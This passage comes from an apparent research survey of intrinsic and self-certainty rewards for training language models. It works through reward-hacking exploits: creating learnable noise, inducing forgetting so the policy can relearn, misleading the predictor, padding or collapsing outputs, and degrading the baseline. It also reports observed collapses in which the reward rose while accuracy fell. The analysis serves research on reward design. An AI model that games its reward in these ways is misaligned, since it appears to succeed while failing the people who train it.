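The limit on reward applies to each source separately, so a policy can collect reward indefinitely if it keeps finding new sources, even if each contains only a little that the predictor hasn't learned.

A policy that writes the predictor's training text can make even noise learnable. The first time an ideal predictor sees a random string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it needs about 312 bits to encode it. If the policy writes the same string repeatedly, the predictor can memorise it and need almost none of those bits for the next repetition. The policy can then start on another string. Testing on fresh data doesn't reveal the exploit, because a source that repeats one string really is predictable. This exploit follows from the definition of learning progress, and the evidence that trivial novelty can disrupt learning comes from games.

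In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) studied a curriculum (a rule for choosing which task a learner practises next) that favoured tasks on which a game agent's success rate was changing. They warn that such an agent could spend forever rearranging silverware into slightly new layouts. To test this in a 2-D version of Minecraft, they mixed 15 useful tasks with 1,023 extremely hard ones and 90 "boring" ones, such as collecting two, three or more pieces of wood. They asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent could already do, and multiplied the chance of choosing a boring task by 0.001.

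This worked better than learning progress alone. But the researchers chose the useful tasks and added the distractions themselves, so we can't tell from the experiment how often trivial tasks would be a problem elsewhere. With this remedy, learning progress also loses its main attraction, which is that it needs no judgement about what is worth learning.

### Forgetting and relearning

A policy that influences what the predictor trains on could also be rewarded more than once for the same progress. For example, a small predictor might be able to fit only one of two texts at a time, so that training on either lowers its loss on that text from 0.8 to 0.1 and raises its loss on the other back to 0.8. If the reward measures progress only on the current text, a policy that alternates between them earns 0.7 on every visit, indefinitely. If the reward measured progress on both texts after each update,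 the 0.7 gained for relearning one text would be cancelled by the 0.7 subtracted for forgetting the other.

Bhaskara and Wang point out that older curiosity rewards use only the latest observation, so they don't discourage forgetting. Their own reward sums over the whole history, so it does penalize forgetting. In this example, though, the sum would still be half the naive reward, because each visit adds a new entry to the history. Their practical version would give the full naive reward, because the critic would learn that the error after an update is 0.1.

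The policy could earn even more by first misleading the predictor. If the predictor gives each answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 50%, teaching it the right one can earn at most 1 bit. If the policy first lowers the predictor's probability for the right answer to 1%, correcting the mistake can earn up to 6.6 bits. This works if the reward leaves out the misleading step or counts only improvements. If the reward counted absolute change, the policy would earn reward for both steps.

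These exploits are inferred from the formulas. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Bhaskara and Wang tested whether their agents had learned to cause forgetting. One protection is to reward the agent only when the predictor beats its previous best score on a fixed test set, as one of the potentials proposed by Lidayan and colleagues does. Relearning up to that score then earns no reward.

### Learning-progress curricula

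With language models, researchers have mostly used learning progress to choose training tasks. A separate selector uses the progress estimate, while the policy is still rewarded for succeeding at the task. Faking progress therefore doesn't directly increase the policy's reward, and the problems so far have come from poor estimates.

Gaven and colleagues trained a language model agent in a text game with a large set of goals. Re-testing the agent on every goal takes too much computation, but updating the estimates only for goals it has just practised misses what it has learned about similar ones. They therefore trained a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success on any goal. Progress is the absolute difference between the current prediction and one from an earlier version of this estimator, and the selector favours goals where this difference is large. The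 agent mastered all the goals, which earlier methods managed only when experts had grouped the goals. However, the prediction for a goal can also change because the estimator is still learning, and that change would count as progress by the agent.

Absolute differences are common in this work. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes the usual rule as giving priority to the largest improvements or deteriorations. This makes sense for a selector, because a skill in decline may need practice, but it also counts every chance fluctuation. If an agent's success rate stays at 50%, two batches of 25 attempts will differ by about 11 percentage points on average, while a task it always passes or always fails will show no difference. A noisy absolute estimate therefore favours tasks of medium difficulty, whether or not the agent is improving at them.

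*PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates learning progress in GRPO training on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. It fits a straight line to each task's recent average reward and combines the slope with the average size of the advantages, which indicates how strongly the task can still change the policy. The combination scored 9.5% higher than advantages alone, which kept directing training to logic puzzles after the rewards there had levelled off. It scored 3.0% higher than slopes alone, which were unreliable on benchmarks where progress is slow. The slope was therefore the more useful of the two signals. *PAC* also divides each slope by the total size of all the slopes, which amplifies noise if every task has stopped improving.

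A progress estimate also gives no guidance on tasks the learner has never solved. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, trained a game agent with 256 goals available. When only one goal counted, a selector based on absolute progress reached success rates of 2% for entering a dungeon, 0% for holding 64 pieces of wood and 0% for placing a furnace. With success rates at or near zero, the selector had almost no progress to measure. When a language model judged, before training, which goals would help with which others and when a goal was within reach, the success rates rose to 44%, 17% and 79%, though they varied a lot between seeds. When all 256 goals counted equally, progress alone did better than choosing goals at random or by medium difficulty.

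The wood goal suggests that a task labelled boring can still be a useful step towards a harder one. On the way to 64 pieces, the improved selector spent much of its time on smaller amounts of wood, and no method that ignored such links between goals ever succeeded. Zhang and colleagues had labelled this kind of task boring and almost entirely removed it.

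## Rewarding predictability and a model's own certainty

An agent rewarded for predictability does best where nothing happens. Neuroscientists and philosophers call this the dark-room problem. Some theories of the brain hold that animals act to minimise surprise, and critics object that such an animal should find a dark, empty room and stay there.

### Does prior expectation rule out the dark room?

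Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* that surprise depends on the model doing the predicting. An animal's model includes expectations about its own life, such as being fed and moving around. An animal that expects to eat every day would find a week without food very surprising, so staying in the dark room would not keep its surprise low.

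The reply works if the expectations are fixed, but they then act as an ordinary reward function. Any reward R(s) for being in state s equals, up to a constant, the log-probability of s under a model that gives each state a probability proportional to exp(R(s)). An agent that minimises surprise could therefore pursue any goal, given suitable expectations. An animal might get such expectations from evolution, but the designer of an artificial agent would have to specify them.

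The reply is much weaker if the expectations adapt to experience. Suppose a predictor starts as if it had seen 100 hours, one of them dark, and adds each new hour to its counts. The surprise in the first hour in the dark room is log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. It falls to 1 bit an hour after 98 hours in the dark and to 0.15 bits after 900. If events outside the room have an entropy of 2 bits an hour, the surprise outside will always average at least 2 bits an hour. An agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore face less total surprise if it stays in the dark room.

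Surprise minimisation has also worked as a method in reinforcement learning. In *SMiRL* (2019), Berseth and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching states that were probable under a model of the states they had already visited. The method suits environments that become chaotic if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, for example, the agent has to clear rows to keep the board looking familiar. In a quiet environment, the same reward encourages the agent to do nothing.

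### Rewards for a language model's own certainty

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models with a predictability reward in which the same model is both policy and predictor. The model writes a solution to a problem and is rewarded according to how confident it was while writing. This method is attractive because nobody has to supply correct answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to an assumption that more confident answers are more likely to be correct.

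Let p_t be the policy's probability distribution over the next token at position t, let y_t be the token it writes there, and let T be the length of the output. The main rewards are:

- **Negative entropy:** −(1/T) · Σ H(p_t), where H is the entropy. The reward rises as the policy's choices at each position narrow.
- **Likelihood:** (1/T) · Σ log p_t(y_t), which is the log-probability of the whole output divided by its length. The literature often calls this "trajectory-level entropy".
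- **Self-certainty:** (1/T) · Σ KL(U‖p_t), where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward rises as p_t moves away from uniform.

Variants use the plain probability of the output, or the gap between the two most likely tokens at each position. Majority voting is a similar method in which the policy answers the same problem several times, and each output gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise.

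Negative entropy and self-certainty sound similar, but they can rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. A policy that gives one token 85% and the others 5% each has an entropy of 0.85 bits and a self-certainty of 1.3 bits. If it instead gives two tokens 49.9% each and the other two 0.1% each, its entropy rises to 1.02 bits because the probability is split between two leading tokens. But its self-certainty also rises, to 3.5 bits, because the formula gives every token equal weight and so mostly measures how little probability the unlikely tokens get.

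With all of these rewards, the policy writes both the target and the predictor's input and is itself the predictor, so the reward uses no outside evidence. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to exploitation and correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

### How the reward sharpens a policy

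A simple case shows exactly what a likelihood reward does to a policy. As with the surprise bonus, π(y) and ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and a frozen reference model give to an output y. If β is now the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy for a reward r(y) has

π(y) proportional to ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

If the reward is the reference model's log-probability, r(y) = log ref(y), the last factor becomes ref(y)^(1/β), and so

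π(y) proportional to ref(y)^(1 + 1/β)

Training with this reward sharpens the distribution by raising each answer's probability to a power greater than 1 and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A surprise bonus lowers the exponent and flattens the distribution. If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 3 and the first answer's probability rises to 0.216/(0.216 + 0.064), or 0.77, which helps only if that answer is right.

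In practice the reward usually comes from the policy's current probabilities, which makes the sharpening stronger. With r(y) = log π(y), the reward minus the KL penalty is (1 − β) · log π(y) + β · log ref(y), and training maximises its average. If β is greater than 1, the best policy is proportional to ref(y)^(β/(β − 1)). If β is 1 or less, the objective no longer discourages concentration, so the best policy puts all its probability on the reference model's most likely output. The table gives the final probability of the answer that started at 0.6.

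| KL weight β | Reward from the frozen reference | Reward from the policy itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1 |

Dividing the reward by output length weakens it. For outputs of 1,000 tokens, the KL weight at which the policy collapses onto one output falls from 1 to 0.001, so a weight of 0.005, typical in these experiments, should prevent the collapse. But GRPO then divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If that standard deviation is below 0.2 nats, the collapse threshold is above 0.005 again, and it keeps rising as the outputs become more alike. This rough calculation suggests that a KL weight of 0.005 may only slow the collapse.

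Sharpening whole outputs can also make a wrong answer more likely than a correct answer that started with the majority. Suppose the policy reaches the right answer 60% of the time, through 60 different solutions with a probability of 1% each, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, always through the same solution. Sharpening with an exponent of 3 raises the wrong answer's share to 99.9%, because its one solution was 40 times as likely as any single correct solution. Majority voting avoids this by counting final answers, regardless of how the policy reached them.

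Voting still sharpens the policy's distribution over answers, though. He et al. prove that if the leading answer stays in the lead and every update makes progress, its share converges to 100%. They checked this on four mathematics problems, training on each separately and drawing 1,024 samples at a time. The leading answers' share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps, and no other answer ever took the lead.

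### Collapse in mathematics

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 competition math problems and tested it on three other problem sets. Early in training, rewards based on majority voting worked at least as well as rewards based on the correct answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell, an observed case of reward hacking.

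The researchers then tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples per problem for each of five rewards. Performance eventually fell under nearly every setting. The most stable combination tested collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. With majority voting, runs with 32 samples per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 collapsed within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer lasted a full pass. A KL weight of 0.005 delayed the collapse by about 40 steps.

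Another experiment shows that the early gains come mostly from amplifying the answers the policy already preferred. The researchers trained the policy separately on each of 25 problems with the likelihood reward. In 22 cases, the correctness of the policy's preferred answer did not change, and the policy only became more confident in it. In the other three, the preferred answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

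### Collapse in code

Programming is a harder test for certainty rewards because two correct solutions can look very different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They compared four certainty rewards with ordinary GRPO, in which the reward came from running the code against tests.

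On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the model trained with negative entropy reached 16.6% after 30 steps, and the model trained with test-based rewards reached 15.4% after 100. All four certainty-trained models then levelled off or got worse. The one trained with self-certainty fell furthest, to 9.3% after 200 steps. The table shows how the outputs had changed by step 100 and gives the range across the four certainty rewards.

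| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Reward from tests, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

The reward also became less informative about which programs work. Jin and colleagues found that, after training, the policy's certainty had risen for both correct and incorrect programs, and the gap between them was smaller than in the model trained on tests.

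The effect of the number of samples is less clear here than in mathematics. With self-certainty, 16 samples per problem gave the worst final accuracy, 9.3%, compared with 14.2% for 12 samples and 14.6% for 8. But the run with 16 samples lasted 200 steps, while the others lasted 70 and 80, so part of the difference may come from longer training. With the other three certainty rewards, 16 samples did not give the worst result.

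The KL penalty comparison has the same problem, because self-certainty training with a weight of 0.005 ended at 13.0% accuracy after only 80 steps. Output length is a fairer comparison. The penalised model still wrote about 1,460 tokens at step 80, while the unpenalised one had dropped below 1,000 by step 90. With the likelihood reward and the reward for the gap between the top two tokens, the penalty raised final accuracy by less than one percentage point. The penalty therefore slowed the collapse but did not prevent it.

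Researchers don't yet know which certainty reward is safest. Self-certainty was one of the steadiest rewards in the mathematics experiments but did worst on code. Higher sampling temperatures delayed collapse for most certainty rewards in mathematics but led to lower final accuracy on code. The mathematics and code studies used different models and ran for different lengths of time, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

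### What collapsed outputs look like

The form of the collapse depends partly on how the reward treats length. Suppose an output has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 bits. Adding 300 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.02 bits each lowers the average to 0.14 bits but raises the total from 50 to 56 bits. A reward for low average entropy therefore favours the padding, while a reward for low total entropy favours stopping early.

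In mathematics experiments, He et al. found that rewarding the plain probability of an output, which shrinks with every added token, produced very short answers. The negative-entropy and likelihood rewards, which use averages, led the model to pad its answers with repeated text. Like a dark room for an agent that minimizes prediction error, repeated text is easy to predict, because after a few repetitions the next token is almost certain.

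Averaged rewards can also lead to short outputs. All four rewards in the code study were averages, and by step 100 they had all produced short, confident programs with little reasoning. In longer runs with 16 samples per problem, three of the four instead led to outputs of about 8,000 tokens, close to the maximum, with almost no entropy.

Rewarding predictability and rewarding a model's own certainty both lead the model to leave out words that show it considering alternatives. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) grouped tokens by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was when writing them. Digits, operators and grammatical words had low entropy, while words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "suppose" had high entropy. A reward for certainty discourages a policy from reaching the points where it would write "maybe", even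 when its first idea is wrong and it needs to find another.

### Model families

The starting model matters more than most training settings. Zhang and colleagues trained four models with five rewards that combined certainty and length in different ways. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got worse from the start with every reward. A version of the Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions improved briefly with four of the rewards and then collapsed. Two Qwen3 models improved a great deal with the same four. The fifth reward summed a positive certainty score over all tokens, so longer outputs received higher rewards, and every model trained with it collapsed.

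Zhang and colleagues report that every method eventually collapsed. They stopped each run at its best validation accuracy, so the published scores come from before the collapse. Although the rewards need no labels, choosing when to stop requires correct answers for the validation problems.

He and colleagues also found that the Llama models they tested collapsed sooner than comparable Qwen models. Within each family, extra training on worked solutions before reinforcement learning made the model more stable, but larger size did not. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than the 4-billion-parameter version, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lasted longer than its 8-billion-parameter relative.

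Stability also depends on the task and the reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 stayed stable on mathematics when majority voting set its rewards, more than 80% of which matched the rewards it would have received from checking against the correct answers. The same model collapsed in the code study, which used certainty rewards.

### The case for certainty rewards

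Rewarding a model's own certainty can produce real early gains. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with outputs limited to about 4,000 tokens, training with total negative entropy as the reward raised Qwen3-8B's average first-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0% to 60.7%. Training with correct answers raised it to 62.6%.

But a reward that ignored certainty and penalised length did better than both, at 63.1%. The researchers suspected that the penalty helped the model finish before the length limit cut it off. When they doubled the limit, the best certainty-based reward scored 68.9% and the length penalty 67.8%. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from shorter answers.

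Jin and colleagues ran a different control, with random rewards. Under a limit of about 16,000 tokens, their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.2% on code after training with random rewards, 14.5% with the best certainty reward, and 18.5% with rewards from tests. An improvement over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that certainty itself was a useful signal.

Rewarding self-certainty gave its best result on code with Qwen3-4B, which reached 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% from training on tests. The lead lasted until the run ended at step 105. On a later set of problems the two methods were almost level, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Jin and colleagues suggest that greater model capacity prevented the severe collapse, but their 7-billion-parameter model did collapse, so size alone can't explain why Qwen3-4B didn't.

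Certainty rewards also seem safer on small sets of problems, such as those used in test-time training, where a policy trains on the questions it has to answer without seeing the solutions. He et al. used majority voting as the reward on the 40 problems of a mathematics competition, and accuracy rose and then held steady on both those problems and another competition. In separate 600-step runs, training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more.

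They attribute this to how little the policy changed. After 600 steps, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Another possible reason is that GRPO stops updating on a problem once every sample gives the same answer, because all the rewards in the group are then equal. With few problems, the policy's samples agree on all of them before it has changed much. With a continuous certainty reward, the updates never quite stop, because small differences between outputs remain and GRPO magnifies them. This fits the code results, where test-time training with certainty rewards on 279 problems delayed the loss of length until about step 70 but didn't prevent it.

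Training on a small set can help even when the votes are wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always incorrect. After 100 steps of training, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on two other competitions had improved. The policy must have learned something other than correct answers, perhaps how to format an answer or finish within the limit. In a related test, training on single problems with mostly wrong answers corrected two problems that the policy had not trained on. However, these two were favourable cases, because training on them directly had also corrected them.

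A model is well calibrated if answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and one of them is right. If the policy is calibrated, its favourite is right on 60% of problems, and a random sample is correct 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Sharpening the policy until it always picks the favourite raises accuracy to 60%. If the policy is overconfident and its favourite is right on only 30% of problems, the same sharpening lowers accuracy from 46% to 30%. Sharpening therefore helps a calibrated model, but on the training problems it gains no more than a majority vote over many samples from the original model, which would also reach 60% without any training.

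Certainty rewards might also save money early in training by replacing some of the testing. Jin and colleagues trained a model on self-certainty for 50 steps and then on tests for 40. It scored 15.1%, close to the 15.4% from using tests throughout, so the early phase didn't improve the final result. Switching at step 105 gave only 12.0%.

He and colleagues propose using the collapse to choose between base models. They count the steps until fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the true ones. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from training on correct answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. As they define it, the test needs correct answers to compute the true rewards, although they say it needs none.

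### Penalising atypical answers

Prediction error can also help to choose between finished answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and a preference reward model picks the one with the highest score. With more answers to choose from, the winner is more likely to be an odd one that the reward model overrates. One remedy is to train a separate error model on typical answers and select the answer with the highest value of

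reward model's score − λ · error model's prediction error

where λ sets the size of the penalty. This is the curiosity bonus of random network distillation with its sign reversed. An unfamiliar answer loses points because the reward model has probably seen little like it.

The formula has the same bias towards typical answers, and it can't distinguish answers that are unusual because they are bad from those that are unusual because they are better. Suppose each sample has a 10% chance of being an unusual correct answer and is otherwise a common wrong one, and the reward model scores the correct answer a point higher. With 16 samples, at least one is correct 81% of the time, and without a penalty the selector picks it. If the penalty lowers the unusual answer's score by more than a point, the selector picks the wrong answer almost every time.

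Log-loss would be a particularly poor choice of error here. The N answers are sampled from the model, so common answers already appear more often among them, and a penalty on log-loss would favour those answers a second time. It would also penalise random choices of wording that don't affect quality, such as an unusual name in a story. Random network distillation would avoid penalising this randomness but would still penalise unfamiliar answers.

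The bias does less damage here than in training, because selection doesn't change the policy. A bad penalty can lower accuracy on the current question, but the model writes unusual answers at the same rate on the next one. This no longer holds if the selected answers become training data. Each round of training would then make typical answers more common, and an error model retrained on them would penalise the remaining unusual ones more heavily.

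## Rewarding reasoning that helps predict a fixed text

In some methods, the policy writes reasoning, a predictor reads it, and the reward depends on how well the predictor then predicts text that already exists, such as the next word of a document or the reference answer to a question. Yang and colleagues call these methods "reference-dependent". Because the target is fixed, the policy can't raise its score by making the target easier to predict, as it could if it were rewarded for predicting its own output.

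In the designs below, the policy also has to write its reasoning before it sees the target, so it can't copy the target into the predictor's input. Some exploits still work, and in several experiments the policy stopped reasoning almost entirely.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Language models start with pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned this task into a reasoning problem with a method they call Reinforcement Pre-Training:

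1. Take the beginning of a document, up to a chosen token.
2. The policy writes eight responses, each with a chain of thought followed by a prediction of what comes next.
3. A response earns 1 if its prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and stops at the end of a token. Otherwise it earns 0.
4. GRPO updates the policy.

Many tokens are obvious without reasoning, and every response then gets a reward of 1. But the policy can't seek out such tokens, because it doesn't choose the positions, and GRPO makes no update when all eight rewards are equal. Easy tokens are therefore more a waste of computation than an opportunity for hacking. Dong and colleagues used a small model to measure the entropy of the next token at each position, and dropped the positions where it was low. Entropy can be high because a token is hard to predict or because it is arbitrary, so the filter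 also keeps positions where reasoning can't help, such as the choice of a variable name.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics problems and their solutions. The table gives the percentage of next tokens the model predicted correctly on held-out text.

| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, direct prediction | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
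| Before training, prediction after reasoning | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After training, prediction after reasoning | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Most of the rise from 3.3% to 45.1% probably comes from learning an unfamiliar task, since the same model reached 41.6% by predicting directly. The gain over direct prediction is 3 to 4 points, and some of that could reflect familiarity with competition solutions, because the models in the comparison had no extra training on this corpus. The results on separate questions with checkable answers are more convincing. Accuracy on them rose from 51.2% to 56.3%, while ordinary next-token training on the same corpus cut it to 10.7%.

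A right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing. If one continuation has a 60% chance of being right, a policy that always names it earns 0.6 on average, whether or not its reasoning adds anything. Guessing appears in the published examples. In one, the model lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as common continuations of "we can go over some". The trained model also used words such as "probably" far more often than the original model did when solving problems, but the two models were doing different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that training caused the difference.

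Dong and colleagues say that an earlier method, Quiet-STaR, was vulnerable to a cruder version of this. Quiet-STaR rewarded thoughts for making the next token more likely, and they report that policies tend to hack this kind of reward by repeating the target token in the thought. They give no experiment to support this. A thought written before the target appears can contain the token only if the policy has guessed it, and Reinforcement Pre-Training also rewards correct guesses.

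Dong and colleagues tried one variant with a worse incentive. A correct prediction received a reward of 1, and a wrong one received the probability that the policy had assigned to that wrong prediction, so a confident mistake could receive 0.99. They report that this variant and two others generally performed about as well as the original reward. A policy could in principle exploit the variant by making confident mistakes, but there is no sign that theirs did.

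### Rewarding the gain in log-likelihood

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the right-or-wrong score with information gain. Their method works as follows:

1. Pick one token at random from a document.
2. The policy reads the text before that token and writes 16 thoughts.
3. For each thought, compute the log-probability that the policy gives to the true token after reading the text and the thought.
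4. Subtract the log-probability that a slowly updated copy of the policy gives to the same token without any thought.
5. Subtract the average reward of the 16 thoughts from each reward, and use the results to update the policy's probabilities for the thoughts.

After each update, the copy keeps 99.9% of its old weights and takes 0.1% from the policy. The reward is

r = log p(token | text, thought) − log p_copy(token | text)

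The table compares this reward with the plain rise in probability, which is roughly what a right-or-wrong score would register on average.

| Probability without the thought | Probability with the thought | RLP reward in nats | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.009 |

Thoughts can earn very little reward on easy tokens. If a token already had a probability of 0.95, even a perfect thought earns only 0.05 nats. Unlike GRPO, RLP doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation within the group, so small rewards lead to small updates. The largest reward in the table goes to a thought that raises the true token's probability from 0.1% to 1%, because the reward depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, however unlikely the token remains.

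The logarithm also penalizes confident guessing. Suppose the next token is "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time, and the predictor already assigns these probabilities. A thought that names "a" and raises its probability to 99% gets a reward of 0.50 nats when the guess is right and −3.69 when it is wrong, which averages −1.18. A guess gets a positive reward on average only if it corrects the predictor's probabilities.

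The benchmark results are good, though they don't all measure reasoning. RLP raised the average score of a 12-billion-parameter model from 42.8% to 61.3%. After the models with and without RLP received the same further training on worked solutions and checkable problems, the gap between them shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Much of the first gain therefore came from something that ordinary later training also teaches, perhaps how to set out an answer. Stronger evidence for the method comes from a comparison with equal computation, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 43.4% with RLP and 38.0% after ordinary pre-training on about 35 times as much text.

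Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and judged them relevant and well written, but the example they published is less impressive. The text is a news story about a school ornament competition that breaks off at "The four winning classes will". In its thought, the model writes that the next sentence will probably add a detail about the contest, and recommends a neutral news tone. This describes the style of the article and hardly narrows down the next word. The reward may not be responsible for this, because the prompt included an instruction to continue in the same style. The example also doesn't show what reward the thought received.

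### Can the policy make its baseline worse?

The reward for a thought would also rise if the copy became worse at predicting without one. If the probability the copy gave a token fell from 0.2 to 0.1, while the policy's probability after a thought stayed at 0.2, the reward would rise from 0 to 0.69 nats, although no prediction had improved.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues reply that the copy can get worse only if the policy gets worse first, which would immediately lower the policy's reward. But the reward scores the policy's predictions only when they follow a thought, so it would not penalise a decline that affected only predictions made without one.

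The averaging step gives better protection. All 16 thoughts at a position share the same no-thought score, so subtracting their average reward cancels that score, and the policy gains nothing by making it worse.

So the baseline has no effect on training, at least in the algorithm as published. *NOVER* (2025), which describes a similar reward based on reference answers, makes the same point about GRPO and omits the baseline. Hatamizadeh and colleagues still tested four update rates for their copy and found average scores of 38.8%, 39.2%, 39.5% and 39.2%. They describe the third rate, which they chose, as a peak. Their formula implies that the rate should make no difference, so these gaps are probably due to chance, unless their code does something the algorithm leaves out.

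A worsening baseline could still mislead anyone who judges progress by the average reward. It would also become exploitable in a method that compared rewards across different texts, because the baseline would no longer cancel. The RLP experiments showed no sign that the baseline got worse. Perplexity, the exponential of the average log-loss in nats, fell from 5.8 to 4.5 on Wikipedia articles. But Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't specify whether the model wrote thoughts during this test, and only a test without thoughts would show whether the baseline got worse.

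### The likelihood of a reference answer

The same idea works for questions that come with a reference answer. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared the main versions on two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. In each version the policy writes a chain of thought, and the reward is one of the following:

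- Match: whether the answer that the policy then writes is the same as the reference.
- Probability: the probability of the whole reference answer, as in a method called VeriFree.
- Average probability: the mean of the probabilities of its tokens, similar to a method called RLPR.
- Log-probability: the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer.
- Average log-probability: the same quantity divided by the number of tokens.
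- JEPO: the logarithm of the average probability across a group of thoughts.

These rewards differ most on long answers. Suppose a reference answer has 200 tokens and a thought raises each token's probability from 0.30 to 0.33. The probability of the whole answer rises from about 10⁻¹⁰⁵ to 10⁻⁹⁶, which is still practically zero, but the log-probability rises by 19 nats.

All the rewards worked on short answers. The table gives results for Llama on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with 32 thoughts per problem. For greedy accuracy, the model always writes its most likely next token, while for sampled accuracy it draws each token at random from its probabilities. The last column gives results for a model fine-tuned to write the reference answer without reasoning first.

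| Measure | Match | Probability | Average probability | Log-probability | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | 42.7% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% | 14.4% |
| Sampled accuracy | 41.4% | 41.4% | 38.4% | 34.7% | 10.0% |
| Perplexity of the reference | 13.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Raising the probability of the right answer from zero to 1% barely changes a reward based on plain probability, but it greatly increases one based on log-probability. A policy trained with log-probability therefore spreads some probability over every plausible answer, which improves perplexity but makes random samples less accurate. The gap was wider for Qwen on a harder set of problems, where sampled accuracy was 25.8% with log-probability and 38.6% with matching, although greedy accuracy was almost the same.

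### Guards for longer answers

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, use a likelihood reward for fiction, where no program can check whether a chapter is right. The policy reads a sketch of the book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the author's real next chapter, once with the plan and once without:

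improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for one from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 for one from 1% up to 2%, and 1 for 2% or more. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) uses the same task and describes the reward as a proxy for the intended goal.

Three features of the design limit hacking. The predictor has the synopsis in both cases, so a plan that only repeats it adds no information. The predictor never changes, so it and the policy can't develop a private code. A policy that has reached 2% gets no more reward for going further.

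The lowest threshold is easy to pass, though. In a chapter of 3,000 tokens, an improvement of 0.05% is only 1.5 nats, so a plan could earn half the maximum reward by raising the probability of a single word from 0.2 to 0.9. The threshold may be deliberately low, because useful plans were rare at first. Before training, the average plan made the prediction 0.06% worse.

An improvement in perplexity also doesn't show whether the plan helped predict content or style. A 2% improvement on the same chapter is about 61 nats. It could come from 61 words about plot events each becoming 1 nat easier to predict, or from a gain of 0.02 nats on every word because the plan suggests the right tense and tone. Gurung and Lapata found that human judges preferred the resulting chapters on almost every measure, most clearly in science fiction and fantasy. The training therefore improved something readers care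 about, but it is unknown how much of the perplexity gain came from style.

*NOVER* uses other safeguards for its reward. Its predictor is a copy of the policy that moves 10% of the way towards it every 100 steps, so that the two don't drift apart. Responses get no reward unless they use the required format. Rewards depend on how each response's perplexity ranks among the responses to the same question, which prevents extreme values from destabilising training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 47.3% across seven sets of tasks, against 38.9% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

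However, its adjustment for length seems to create a new exploit. *NOVER* computes perplexity as

exp( average loss on the answer / (1 + log of the number of reasoning tokens) )

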